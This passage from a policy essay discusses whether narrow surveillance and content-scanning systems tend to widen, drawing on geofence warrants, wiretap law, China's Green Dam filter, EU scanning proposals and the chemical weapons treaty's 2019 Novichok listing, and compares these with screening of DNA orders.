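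In a follow-up, *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance* (2016), Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford provide experimental evidence that such searches are practical. They also want the search rules to be public, even though the data are secret. This arrangement suits catching catastrophic misuse better than Parliament's does, because the person planning an attack may be someone nobody suspects. But it means searching everybody, which Parliament wants to prevent.

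Requiring a second party's approval protects people only if that party is willing to refuse. In *Chatrie*, the judge approved the warrant at the start, and police then narrowed the list of phones. A lower court later found that the warrant plainly violated the Constitution but let prosecutors use the evidence because the police had acted in good faith. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026), the Supreme Court left it to an appeals court to decide whether the warrant was reasonable. Wiretap law has a similar weakness, because the federal statute does not require courts to exclude illegally intercepted electronic messages, as Granick (2019) notes in *Wiretap Act ‘Super Warrants’*.

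### Do narrow monitors always widen?

One reason to expect the list to grow is that building a scanner and persuading the public to accept it takes a lot of money and effort, but adding another item to its list takes almost none. Abelson and colleagues point out that democracies have long restrained the police partly by making searches expensive. After an attack, politicians will want to use whatever tools exist. Each addition may be reasonable by itself, and nobody has to defend the whole list as a new proposal.

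There are also precedents. In 2009, China required every new computer to have Green Dam, which the government presented as a pornography filter. The software also searched for terms such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned religious movement, and reported them to the authorities. In democracies, Facebook has released image-matching tools intended for both child abuse and terrorism, and EU officials have suggested scanning for terrorism and organised crime too. This is a smaller-scale version of the danger Bostrom called turnkey totalitarianism.

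*Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022), by two British intelligence officials, replies that these risks are real but not unprecedented. It argues that people should assess each design in the service that would use it, and that the risk to privacy is probably manageable in most cases. Officials whose agencies might benefit from scanning have an interest in that conclusion, but some evidence supports it. Public opposition stopped Apple's plan before it began, and the EU's proposal has become narrower in important ways over four years of negotiation, though the Irish presidency's changes would reverse part of that.

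Narrow monitors do not always widen. The evidence that they tend to is strong when one government or company controls a software list, and weaker when rivals have to agree on each change. But a list meant to catch catastrophic misuse has to grow, because a fixed list will miss new pathogens and AI-designed proteins.

The chemical weapons treaty shows one way to control a list's growth. In March 2018, someone used a Novichok nerve agent to poison a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury. Novichok agents were not on the treaty's list. Its members agreed to add them in November 2019, the first change in the list's history. Russia, which Britain blamed for the attack, joined the consensus. A process that needs the accused government's consent is very hard to abuse, but it took 20 months to list a weapon that experts had known about for decades. That would be too slow for screening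 a suspicious DNA order, which a company can hold for only a few days.
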